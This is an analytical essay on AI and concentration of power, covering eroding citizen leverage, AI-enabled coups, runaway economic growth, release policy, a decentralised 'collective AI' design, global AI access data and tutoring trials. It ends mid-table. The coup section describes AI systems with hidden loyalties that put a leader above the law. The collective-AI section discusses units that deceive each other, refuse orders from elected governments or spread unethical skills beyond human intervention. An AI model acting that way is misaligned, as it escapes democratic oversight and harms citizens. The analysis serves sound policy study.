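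If AI did most of the work, governments could get most of their revenue by taxing AI profits, and they would lose little by neglecting their citizens' education or ignoring their demands. AI could also replace many police and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler cannot safely mistreat their families, but machines have no families. Better surveillance could also let a government stop protests before they grew. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen without anyone planning it. Governments would adopt AI because it was cheaper and because rival states were adopting it, and companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that didn't.

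In the milder outcome they describe, people are safe and prosperous but their votes decide very little, like the slave with the kindly master. In the worse one, machines outbid people for land and energy, and many people cannot afford necessities. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores a similar disaster, which he considers a tail risk (unlikely but extreme). He argues that an elite that no longer needed workers would have no incentive to support a universal basic income. If he is right, governments might abandon plans to share the gains just when people came to depend on those plans.

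The closest real cases are rentier states, which live mainly on income from oil or other resources instead of taxing their citizens. Many treat their citizens badly, but the results vary widely. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, when the autocrats who still ruled them in 2014 came to power. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think the difference depends largely on whether rulers feared for their survival and bought support with public services. Norway has done better than either country. It was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more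 than $300,000 per citizen.

A government that does not need its people's taxes may still treat them well if they can vote it out, as in Norway, or threaten to rebel, as in Oman. Oman's example is less reassuring because AI police could remove the fear of revolt. Norway's is more encouraging because voters don't have to be productive to matter. Politicians court pensioners even though few of them work. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and nobody knows how well elections would protect people if hardly anyone worked.

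Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that scenarios like this one include only the feedback that makes things worse and leave out the conflict that such losses would provoke. This objection has some historical support. Carvalho himself recalls that the upheavals of the industrial revolution led governments to build welfare states because they feared socialist revolutions. But Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to weaken such opposition by influencing policy and public opinion.

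Jedlička is right that people would probably resist. Their resistance would be most effective while workers could still strike and soldiers could still refuse orders, so a lot depends on whether people secure lasting rights before they lose that leverage.

### Workforces that obey a few people

The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, uses these figures to show how much human cooperation large undertakings have required. Employees can refuse, resign or talk to journalists, but a leader who could replace them with AI agents would no longer have to persuade them to cooperate.

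The research group Forethought thinks unequal control of AI could allow a few people to seize a state, even an established democracy. *AI-enabled coups* describes AI systems that openly put a leader's orders above the law, and others whose developers have given them a hidden loyalty. The danger would be greater if one group had exclusive access to the most capable models. A coup could happen much faster than the gradual loss of bargaining power, while most people still had jobs, but it would require someone who wanted to seize power.

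A coup using AI also requires the AI to outperform leading experts at work such as strategic planning and to obey the plotters reliably. Officials also have to hand it important tasks with few people watching. As 80,000 Hours points out, people who feared that an AI might turn on them would be less willing to use it to seize power. Progress in making AI obedient could therefore make a coup easier, unless developers also made AI put the law above any individual.

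Coups almost never happen in mature democracies. That record is only partly reassuring, because past coups needed many people to join in or stand aside, and a coup with an AI workforce might not.

Forethought recommends that developers train models to follow the law and check them for hidden loyalties. It wants governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no one person directs enough of it to seize power. It admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. Closer government control of AI companies makes it harder for a chief executive to seize power, but it may make it easier for a government official. Giving legislatures, courts and outside auditors their own access to the technology seems safer than relying on one overseer.

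### A growing economic lead

The owner of an advanced AI system might also come to dominate without breaking any law, by growing faster than everyone else. If a company or country that produces 1% of the world's output grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, it would produce more than half of the world's output after about 20 years.

| Year | Fast grower's output | Everyone else's output | Fast grower's share |
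|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 10 | 14 | 133 | 9% |
| 20 | 190 | 179 | 52% |
| 30 | 2,620 | 240 | 92% |

The two outputs are equal when (1.30/1.03)^t = 99, which happens after 19.7 years.

Nobody becomes poorer in this example. After 30 years, everyone else produces 2.4 times as much as at the start. If the fast grower then gave away 5% of its output, everyone else's income would rise by another 55%, but the fast grower would still have 87% of the total. Even very generous sharing of benefits could therefore leave it almost as dominant as before.

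The example assumes that a huge difference in growth lasts for decades. If the rest of the world copied the new methods well enough to grow by 15% a year, the fast grower would need 37 years to reach half of world output. If others caught up completely after ten years and then grew just as fast, its share would stay at about 9%. The starting point of 1% of world output is also high for a company. According to 80,000 Hours, no company earns that much today.

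Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives a reason why one country's lead might widen even if all countries have the same technology. When economies grow at the same steady rate, their shares of the total don't change. But if AI and robots could do all kinds of work, a country could turn its output directly into more labour, and larger economies might then grow faster. Suppose each country's growth rate is proportional to the size of its economy, and one economy starts at twice the size of another, growing by 4% a year against 2%. The larger economy's share of their combined output would rise from 67% to 86% in 20 years and to 96% in 24. The formula gives infinite output at 25 years, so it can't hold for long. Forethought also notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

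Trade is one obstacle to a country using AI to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and grow faster as a bloc. A country or alliance would need more than half of world output to leave the rest behind. America and its allies together already have that much, but no country is self-sufficient. To make advanced chips without the Dutch company ASML, a country would have to rediscover much of ASML's expertise.

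Copying is probably a bigger obstacle. Followers can buy a product, take it apart or hire people who understand it, which is easier than inventing the technology. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad. If a German factory used an American model to learn how to make better robots, the robots and much of the practical knowledge would be in Germany. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks this is most likely to happen if the United States and its allies extend their present controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries.

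A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argued that leaks would stop once AI systems did the secret research, because no human employees would know anything worth stealing. Even a small country with a long enough head start might then outgrow the rest, provided that nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Those conditions are important because a small country would need materials from abroad long before it was strong enough to ignore its neighbours.

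Members of a dominant alliance would have their own reason to hesitate before leaving others behind. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology might hold the alliance together, but some members would probably worry about being left behind next.

A single company would find it even harder. Forethought estimates that the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. To match that, a company that started with $1 trillion and had nine months before rivals caught up would need its factories and robots to double every month. Forethought originally estimated that they would take about a year to double soon after AGI, leaving the company with only $1.7 trillion when its lead ended. Forethought now considers success more plausible, because an AI that had first improved itself might develop much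 faster ways to build. Even then, a government would have strong reason to intervene before a company acquired that much industrial strength.

A share of world output is a poor measure of power. A company that made half the world's luxury goods could not force a government to do much, but a far smaller one might be able to if every hospital ran on its software. Carvalho suggests that AI companies could create the equivalent of a national strike by denying a country access to essential systems. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that concentrated power does most harm when people cannot understand a decision or have it reviewed, negotiate terms, or change providers. Poor countries are especially exposed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, records the concern that institutions in the global north could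 use AI to react much faster than those in the global south.

### What might keep power spread out

Competition protects users if they can switch suppliers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supplied 88% of the language-model services that businesses used through programming interfaces. The paper includes the figure because a fault in one service could affect many businesses at once. Three suppliers are still much better than one, because if one cuts off a customer, that customer can go to another.

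Competition doesn't help much with the loss of bargaining power. If ten companies sell cheap AI police, a government can replace its human police more easily than if one company sells expensive ones. Carvalho recommends competition policy, but he says that only the first of his three mechanisms, in which AI companies come to dominate the economy, depends on how easily rivals can catch up. The other two include the breakdown of democratic institutions.

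Open-weight models offer further protection, because the best of them are only some months behind the leading models. If a company abused its position, customers with enough compute could soon switch to free alternatives. This protection weakens as growth speeds up. If a leader's output grows by 30% a year, a rival following the same path six months behind has about 12% less. If output doubles every month, as the company Forethought describes would need, the rival has one sixty-fourth as much.

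Several critics doubt that change will come so quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society, but they expect people and organisations to set the pace. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic model still has to retrain staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor took a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute that compared AI to electricity and the internet. Slow adoption would give rivals time to copy the leaders and legislatures time to act. Kapoor and colleagues call for serious reforms and do not assume that existing institutions are good enough.

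This is a strong reply to predictions that one company will overtake the world within months, but a weaker one to Kulveit and colleagues, whose scenario is gradual. Adoption could also be slow on average but much faster in some institutions. Hospitals might take 20 years to reorganise around AI, while a security ministry with emergency powers might take two.

### The danger of wide release

Other critics think spreading AI widely is the greater danger. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped to develop modern AI, names three kinds of catastrophe that AI could cause: destructive chaos from weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AI systems. Bengio wants countries to manage the technology as a global public good. This would be difficult because a measure against one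 of these dangers can make another worse.

If every developer published its most capable model, no company could cut off its critics' access, but a small group that wanted to start an epidemic might get expert help from a model. Some users would remove the safeguards, and nobody could recall the copies if a model turned out to be dangerous in itself.

If governments permitted only one closely guarded AI project, terrorists would find it harder to get help, and the project would have less reason to skip safety tests because it would have no competitors. But its leaders would have exclusive access to the technology, which would make a coup easier. Allowing several rival companies is a compromise. Users can choose between them, and the companies can keep dangerous abilities away from the public, but competition gives each company a reason to hurry.

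80,000 Hours accepts that a single AI developer could reduce misuse and racing, and that a single dominant country would remove the risk of war between great powers. It also accepts that people without political power might still live in great material comfort if their rulers allowed it. But it argues that there are other ways to manage these risks, and that a struggle to become the sole winner could make governments and companies more reckless.

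Supporters of restriction can also argue that a developer can release a model later but can't take it back afterwards. This is a good reason not to publish a model that would substantially help someone make a biological weapon. It is a weaker reason to restrict models in general, because a group that used the delay to entrench itself might be as hard to remove as a released model is to recall.

The right policy therefore depends on the capability. Keeping a good translation model secret would prevent very little harm. For more dangerous systems, 80,000 Hours suggests giving access to several trusted bodies, such as the US Congress and independent auditors, so that no one has a monopoly. Seger and colleagues wanted designated users to produce medicines for everyone, whereas these trusted bodies could also check what the owner was doing. Under this arrangement, most Americans would have a say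 only through their representatives, and people in other countries might have none.

Somebody also has to decide which models are too dangerous to release. A company could exaggerate the danger to protect its sales, and a government could do the same to keep foreigners behind. The enforced withdrawal of two frontier models in 2026 showed that such decisions are already being made.

Better defences would make it easier to choose between releasing a model publicly and leaving it with a few owners. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected part of the response to AI risks. If laboratories could detect a new pathogen quickly and produce a vaccine in weeks, for example, a public model with some biological knowledge would be less dangerous, and there would be less reason to restrict it.

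### A network with no centre

Some computer scientists think they can build AI in a way that prevents a few large systems from dominating. In *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge* (2024), Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues imagine a worldwide network of separate units that learn by themselves and teach one another. A unit might be a robot, a spacecraft or a computer attached to a medical scanner. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the work.

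Each unit has to keep learning while people use it. Developers usually train a model and then freeze it, partly because a model that learns something new tends to lose skills it already had, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers can reduce it by mixing old examples into the new training, limiting changes to the parameters that earlier tasks rely on, or reserving different parts of the model for different tasks. In this design, each unit learns on its own hardware, near its sensors, so it has to divide limited power and memory between learning and its ordinary job.

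The units then pass on what they have learned. Suppose a scanner in one hospital learns to recognise a rare tumour. It could send its images to other hospitals, where even a very different kind of model could learn from them, but images use a lot of bandwidth and may reveal private information. It could instead send parameters, which store what it learned from the images more compactly. One method sends only a mask, a pattern that selects the parts of a network needed for a task. This uses little bandwidth, but the other hospitals must already have the same underlying network. Units can also exchange descriptions of the tasks they know, or an entire learning procedure.

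A unit can share knowledge by broadcasting it or by answering requests. Broadcasting gets a discovery to everyone as soon as possible, but a million units might flood the network with repetitions. Requesting help only when a unit meets a problem it can't solve saves bandwidth, but the unit needs a way to describe the problem and may miss useful knowledge it didn't request.

No central authority coordinates the exchanges. This is the main difference from most federated learning, an established method in which phones or hospitals train models on their own data and send updates to one server, which combines them. The computer scientist Andrea Soltoggio told TNW in *Scientists think 'collective AI' will resemble Star Trek's Borg* (2024) that a unit could join by contacting one existing member, which would give it the addresses of others, and could leave at any time.

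Soltoggio and colleagues expect such a network to learn faster than a single unit and to keep most of its knowledge if some units fail. Their graphs of these advantages show fictional agents, but researchers have built some parts of such a network. In one experiment, agents asked one another for masks and used the ones that suited their current task. Other systems share stored examples to help radiologists find anatomical landmarks. These experiments show that machines can exchange skills, but they are far from showing that a worldwide network would work.

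### Whether it would be a democracy

Soltoggio and colleagues say that units with their own objectives could form a "democracy of AI" and counter the rise of a few large, centralised models. In Loughborough University's 2024 announcement of their paper, Soltoggio says this would significantly reduce the risk of "domination by few large systems".

The comparison with democracy is misleading. Citizens of a democracy have equal votes and can remove the people who govern them. The units in this design can act independently and communicate, but that does not give them votes. Even if they had votes, a person who owned no unit would have no say.

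The design would also work if one company owned every unit. TNW points out that firms that refuse to share with outsiders could still build collectives of their own. Suppose a company owned 900,000 of the world's million delivery robots. The robots could teach one another directly, without a central server, but the company would still control them. It could choose their objectives and withdraw them from any city it was in dispute with.

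Soltoggio and colleagues assume, but do not demonstrate, that units will not share knowledge to deceive or undermine one another, and they claim benefits for the collective under that assumption. Competing owners may behave differently. For example, 100 rival farms might each have their own unit, and an experiment that costs $10,000 might be worth $500 to each farm. The experiment would be worth $50,000 to the farms together, but a farm that paid for it alone would lose $9,500, so each would rather wait for another to do it. A farm might even profit from giving its rivals bad advice.

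The paper later discusses deception as a risk. It suggests that units could test new knowledge before using it or deal only with a trusted group. Testing works well when the answer is quick to check, but it may take a whole season to find out that a farm planted the wrong seed. Somebody must also decide who belongs to a trusted group, and that person or organisation has some of the power the design was meant to remove.

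A decentralised AI network could also become centralised as it grows. Soltoggio and colleagues say that a large network might need hubs and a way to search for knowledge, just as people need search engines to use the internet. The operator of the main hub could favour its own units or exclude a competitor's. Veitas and Weinbaum's common platform had the same weakness.

If the network worked without a centre, it would be hard to hold anyone responsible for what it did. Soltoggio and colleagues warn that units could spread an illegal or unethical skill before people had time to intervene, and that shutting down some of the units might not remove it. A decentralised network would therefore make concentration of power less likely but increase the danger of misuse and loss of control.

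Soltoggio told TNW that he hoped scientists would give AI units their own goals instead of building "armies of order-following AI systems". A would-be dictator would find such units harder to use because they could refuse orders. But they might also refuse orders from an elected government, and people would then need some other way to correct them.

The leading AI systems in 2026 do not follow this design. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem were a collective in the broad sense, but one company controlled them all. Soltoggio predicted in 2024 that large, expensive models that neither share knowledge nor keep learning "will not survive". Such models have stayed ahead so far, though they may still disappear.

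Small units might depend on large models. Training GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, cost more than $100 million, so most owners of small units could not build anything similar. They could add skills to a large model that somebody else had trained, but units that exchange masks need the same underlying network. If one company owned that network, it could change its terms or stop supplying the network, so an open-weight model would be a safer foundation.

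A network of clinics would come closer to democracy if the clinics owned their units, built them on a published model and elected the people who ran the hub. The technical design allows these rules but does not require them, so the clinics would have to agree to them. Patients would also need some influence over the clinics, perhaps through elected health boards.

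## Measurements of who has AI now

To join such a network, a clinic would need electricity, an internet connection, computing power, a model that works in its patients' language, and staff who know how to use it. Researchers measure each of these separately, and a country can do well on one and badly on another.

The broadest collection of measurements is the *Preliminary Report* published on 1 July 2026 by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 scientists and other experts from every region. The panel found that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but that access to AI tools alone "does not produce equal benefit", because people also need data, skills and working institutions. It also treats access as only part of the divide, because a country that relies on foreign models and data centres may gain the use of AI while losing practical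 control over its standards and safeguards.

### Electricity, internet and skills

A quarter of the world's people are still offline, according to the panel. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) compares AI use in the Global North, roughly the richer countries, and the Global South in the first three months of 2026, alongside older figures for what AI use depends on. The gaps and ratios in the table are calculated from Microsoft's percentages.

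| | North | South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% | 9.2 | 1.10 |
| Internet | 90.1% | 65.7% | 24.4 | 1.37 |
| Basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% | 21.9 | 1.45 |
| Use of generative AI | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |

The ratio grows at every step. Connecting people would therefore narrow the gap, but probably not close it. If the South had as much internet access as the North, and its connected people used AI at the same rate as now, AI use in the South would rise from 15.4% to 21.1%, closing a little under half of the gap. This estimate may be too optimistic, since people without a connection are usually poorer than their connected neighbours and might use AI less once connected. The figures are also not fully independent, because Microsoft uses data on internet access to estimate AI use.

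The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists the same obstacles and adds weak management and weak institutions. Management and institutions are harder to measure than power lines, so they tend to be missing from tables like this one.

### Where the compute is

The panel reports that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%. The United States therefore had about 20 times as much per person as China and about 140 times as much as the rest of the world. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* measures the capacity of all data centres instead, and puts the combined American and Chinese share at 86%.

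These figures cover only clusters that researchers know about, and a government or company may keep others secret. They also show where the chips are rather than who benefits from them, since people in Lagos may be using a data centre in Virginia.

The American share is unlikely to fall soon. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle are on course to spend about $770 billion in 2026, mostly on infrastructure of this kind, which the panel estimates is around three times what the rest of the world spends. If new capacity is also split three to one, the United States will keep about three-quarters of the total.

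In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Vili Lehdonvirta, Bóxī Wú and Zoe Hawkins mapped in more detail which kinds of chips the largest cloud companies offered in each country. They called countries with chips advanced enough to train powerful models the Compute North. Countries in the Compute South had only chips better suited to running already trained models. They called the remaining countries, which had neither kind, compute deserts. The groups do not exactly match the usual division into rich and poor countries.

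A government in the Compute North can inspect or stop a training run on its territory. In the Compute South, a government can set rules for how local data centres run a finished model, but it has no say over what went into the model. A government in a compute desert has to rely on data centres under other countries' laws. The map covers only public cloud services, and it records the type of chip in each place but not the number. It also places data centres by location, although the owner may be from another country. If an American company owns a data centre in Johannesburg, South African law applies to the building, but the company decides which customers get the chips.

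The machines that make the chips come from even fewer places. According to the panel, ASML holds at least 80% of the world market in the most advanced chip-printing machines, as does TSMC of Taiwan in making leading-edge chips and Nvidia in designing AI chips. A country that makes nothing other countries need is in a weak position to bargain for chips.

### Who makes the models

American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and institutions elsewhere 13. Private companies produced 91% of the total. The panel concludes that private firms make many decisions about training data, safeguards and who gets access internally.

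China accounts for a third of the notable models, about twice its share of the known compute. Chinese developers may be using their chips more efficiently, or the list of known clusters may omit some of China's. A count of models is also a crude measure, because a small specialised model counts as much as a frontier model. American and Chinese companies make nearly all of the leading general-purpose models.

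Most countries probably don't need to make their own AI models. The World Bank thinks developing economies can gain most by adapting cheap, specialised "small AI" to local languages and needs. Open-weight models make this easier, and the panel notes that they also let a country keep sensitive data at home. This is good advice for a health ministry with a limited budget, though the ministry would still depend on someone else to publish the next model.

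### Who uses AI

AI use is not highest in the countries with the most compute. In the second quarter of 2026, 33.0% of working-age Americans used AI, which put the United States 21st in the world, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese report on Microsoft's figures. The United Arab Emirates came first with 73.3% and Singapore second with 64.3%, according to the Thai news site RYT9's report on the same figures (2026). People in Singapore are about twice as likely as Americans to use AI, but American companies could withdraw many of the models used there.

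Worldwide, 18.8% of working-age people used AI, with 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South. These percentages imply that about four-fifths of working-age people live in the South. About two-thirds of AI users therefore live there too, even though about five out of six working-age people in the South do not use AI.

Microsoft counts people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. It starts from anonymised data on how people use Microsoft software, then adjusts for the devices people own, internet access and population. The adjustment matters most in countries where people go online mainly by phone, because few phones run Microsoft's operating system. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that coverage is also limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

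A rough check suggests that the estimate may be low. The world has about 5.3 billion people of working age, so 18.8% is about one billion people. Yet OpenAI reports nearly a billion weekly users for ChatGPT alone, and several other companies report hundreds of millions each. Many people use more than one service, some users are children or pensioners, and one person can have two accounts. The panel points out that no company publishes a comparable total across all services, so nobody can say how much of the difference these factors explain.

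The Anthropic Economic Index divides a country's share of all use of Claude, Anthropic's model, by its share of the world's working-age people. A score of 1 means that a country uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population. In September 2025 Singapore scored about 4.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. The index measures how much people use Claude, whereas Microsoft counts someone who asked a single question the same as someone who works with AI all day. But the index covers only Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in China, and India's score may be low partly because Indians prefer ChatGPT.

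*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI's researchers, took a third approach by measuring growth. By May 2025, use of ChatGPT was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. Growth rates are often high where there are few users to begin with, so this doesn't necessarily mean the gap is closing quickly.

All three companies are measuring their own customers or people who use their software. They also have an interest in the results, because a company that promises to benefit everyone has reason to want customers everywhere. The figures can still be accurate, and Microsoft has published several that reflect poorly on the United States and weaken the hope of equal access. But an independent survey using the same questions in every country would be better evidence.

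### Whether the gaps are closing

Microsoft has now published four comparable figures for North and South.

| Period | North | South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January to March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April to June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

In absolute terms the gap is widening, from 9.8 points to 12.6. In relative terms it has barely changed.

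The gap in percentage points and the ratio can also move in opposite directions, as they did for Thailand. Microsoft reported that AI use there grew by 36.4% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, to 12.4%, which implies a starting level of about 9.1%. By the second quarter of 2026 it had reached 13.4%, according to RYT9. Use in the North rose from 22.9% in the first half of 2025 to 28.8% in the second quarter of 2026. The North's lead over Thailand therefore grew from 13.8 points to 15.4, while the ratio between them fell from 2.5 to 2.1. Thailand could accurately be described as either falling behind or catching up, depending on the measure used.

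The absolute gap in use of a technology usually widens early in its spread and narrows only when the leaders run out of new users. If AI use in both North and South grew by 25% a year, close to the recent rate, it would reach about 88% in the North and 49% in the South after five years. The gap would be nearly 40 points, even though use had grown at the same rate in both. The electricity gap is now the smallest of the four because it has already widened and narrowed, but that took many decades, during which people in the South went without electricity.

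The better measure depends on why the gap matters. To someone who thinks everyone should have enough, neither measure is very important, and the South's own 16.2% matters more. The ratio matters more if people compete with one another, as when translators in Bangkok and Berlin bid for the same work.

### Free accounts, subscriptions and agents

A usage survey counts a student with a free account the same as a bank with a thousand paid agents. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, which is a small expense for most Americans but nearly a quarter of the average income in a country where people earn $1,000 a year. Most people there would have to rely on free services, which usually limit use of the best models, and the company can change those limits at any time.

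Agents make these differences larger. Matthew Sharp and his colleagues introduced the term "agentic inequality" in a 2025 paper of that name, for inequality in whether people have agents, how good the agents are and how many they can use. They think it differs from earlier digital divides because an agent acts for its owner and may deal directly with other people's agents. Suppose a tenant uses a free assistant to dispute a rent increase, and the landlord's company uses a better agent that has already analysed every similar dispute in the city. The tenant has access to AI but may still be worse off than if both sides had written their own letters.

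Quantity is the easiest of the three to price. At Willison's estimate of $6.5 million for the Navier–Stokes work, each of the 10,000 agents would have cost about $650 for less than four days. That is nearly eight months' income for a person who earns $1,000 a year.

Companies are also moving towards charging by the amount of work agents do. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the number of customers paying by use for Microsoft's Copilot assistant grew by more than 75% in the three months to the end of September 2026. On GitHub, Microsoft's service for programmers, spending of credits on agent features more than doubled. Two people with the same flat subscription can use about the same amount, but when the price depends on use, the number of agents working for someone depends on their budget. Charging this way is reasonable, because somebody has to pay for the compute each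 agent uses, but it makes equal access to an account a weaker guide to equal access to AI.

Nobody has yet published a count of AI agents per person by country. Such a count would probably follow the distribution of compute more closely than the distribution of users.

### Languages

People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train and test AI models on only a small fraction of them. The panel cites an estimate that over 1,000 of the languages they leave out already have enough speakers, digital infrastructure and data to be included properly.

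Errors in machine translation can be dangerous. Between 7 and 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak Tigrinya. Machine translation into or out of it has rendered "smallpox" as "syphilis", and patients have been told through it that they had received intravenous insecticides instead of antibiotics. The panel also found that models are more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little digital text, so speakers of these languages get worse service and weaker protection.

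Microsoft describes much faster progress, with Japanese as its main example. On a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, an OpenAI model from 2023 scored 70% in English and 50% in Japanese. A 2024 model scored 89% in English and 80% in Japanese. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5 scored 85% in English and 87% in Japanese in 2025. Japan's AI use grew by about a third between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, and Microsoft thinks the models' better Japanese is part of the reason. New government policies took effect in the same period, so better Japanese may not explain all of the growth.

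The panel, by contrast, says recent studies find that the gaps between dominant and underrepresented languages are not narrowing. Both can be right. AI companies have far more reason to improve their models' Japanese than their Tigrinya, because Japan has over 120 million people, a great deal of text and customers who can pay. Microsoft also cites a test in 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, but the average score can rise while the weakest languages stay behind, and the test leaves out thousands of other languages. A model that scores well on exam questions also may not understand a frightened patient describing her symptoms.

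Language seems to affect who uses AI. Microsoft found lower use in countries whose main languages have little digital text, even after allowing for income and internet access.

The same sentence can also cost more in one language than in another. Providers charge by the token, and the programs that split text into tokens use fewer of them for languages that were common in their training data. Aleksandar Petrov and his colleagues found in 2023 that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in some languages as in others. Newer programs have reduced the difference for many languages. Where it remains, users pay more, wait longer and reach the limits of free accounts sooner. The token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose would then be highest for people who already pay the most for the same text.

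### Models the public cannot use

Every count of users so far covers models available to customers. The best model at any given time may be one that only its developer's staff can use, like the internal OpenAI model behind the Navier–Stokes proof.

Developers release other models only to a few chosen partners. In April 2026, AI developers and large technology and financial companies began using new models, withheld from the general public, to find security flaws in widely used software. The panel names Anthropic's Mythos as the latest in this line of models. On a test in which an agent has to reproduce 1,507 known flaws, the best restricted model succeeded 83.1% of the time, compared with 66.6% for the previous generation.

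The developers had a good reason to hold the models back, since a model that finds security flaws can help attackers as easily as defenders. People without access also benefited. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed between 20 and 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, and anyone who updates the browser gets the fixes free. This resembles the arrangement Seger and colleagues suggested for medicines, in which a few trusted users produce something for everyone. It has the same weakness, because the developers chose the partners and the partners chose what to repair, so the software that runs a small country's tax office, for example, may have had to wait.

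Outsiders cannot easily tell how far ahead the unreleased models are. The panel says that even government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. It cites a study in which the length of the software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, if a laboratory uses a model for six months before releasing it, its agents could handle tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the public's agents can. A laboratory can also use that lead to build its next model, and the panel notes that access to frontier models is becoming more important for producing new ones.

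Equal use of public models would not narrow this gap. Thailand could overtake Singapore in Microsoft's ranking even if no Thai researcher could try the strongest models. The ranking counts people, not agents, so OpenAI's staff would have had the same tiny effect on it if they had run a million agents on the Navier–Stokes problem instead of 10,000.

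## Trials of whether access to AI helps people equally

The larger randomised trials of AI can show whether it did more for people who were already doing well or for people who were struggling.

### Classrooms in Sierra Leone and Nigeria

Between October and December 2025, Google and the education organisation Fab AI tested an AI tutor with 1,763 students in 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. According to Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), they randomly assigned half the mathematics classrooms in each school and year group to use a tutoring mode of Google's Gemini model in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. The other classrooms kept their ordinary lessons. Teachers planned each AI lesson and wrote the first prompts. Students worked in pairs on a shared tablet or computer, then discussed what they had learned as a class. Gemini mostly responded with guiding questions,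 and only 2.1% of its messages gave a direct solution.

Students in the AI classrooms finished 0.26 standard deviations ahead, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Google equates this gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. The result is encouraging but imprecise, since the data are compatible with a gain anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49. If the analysis leaves out students' earlier scores, the gain falls to 0.22 and chance could plausibly explain it.

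Students who started out stronger in mathematics gained more, with a benefit 0.195 standard deviations larger for each additional standard deviation in their starting score. The tutor seems to have helped only the eighth-grade classrooms, which gained about 0.35 standard deviations. Seventh-grade classrooms with the tutor did slightly worse than those without AI. Only 16 seventh-grade classrooms took part, so this may be partly luck, but students may also need to know some mathematics before they can learn more from a tutor. Poor reading does not seem to be the reason, because students' reading scores made no clear difference to their gains. Google accepts that new educational technology often widens gaps, and says that more capable AI will not fix this by itself.

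A World Bank team found a similar pattern in Benin City, Nigeria (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*). They invited first-year students at nine public senior secondary schools to after-school English sessions with Microsoft's Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. About half volunteered, and the team selected participants from among them by lottery. After six weeks, those selected scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the other volunteers on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and 0.24 higher on the English part. They also scored 0.21 higher on their regular English exam, which covered the whole year's work.

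The comparison favoured AI, because the winners could attend up to 18 extra hours of guided English and the losers had none. Some of the gain may have come from the extra time and the teachers who supervised it. Students with better marks and those from better-off families gained more than others, so the programme widened those two gaps. It narrowed the gap between girls and boys, because girls started behind and gained more.

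Neither trial reached the worst-equipped schools. The Nigerian team chose schools with computer labs, and in Sierra Leone each school had a monitor who charged the tablets and dealt with faults. A cheaper approach may be possible. De Simone and colleagues mention a trial in Ghana in which students used an AI mathematics tutor through a phone messaging app for an hour a week and gained 0.36 standard deviations.

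### A higher average and a wider gap

The table shows the final scores of three students, predicted from Google's estimates from Sierra Leone. The estimated gain from AI is 0.250 + 0.195 × the student's starting score, measured in standard deviations from the average. Zero in the table is the final score of an average student without AI.

| Starting score | Final score without AI | Final score with AI | Gain |
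|---|---|---|---|
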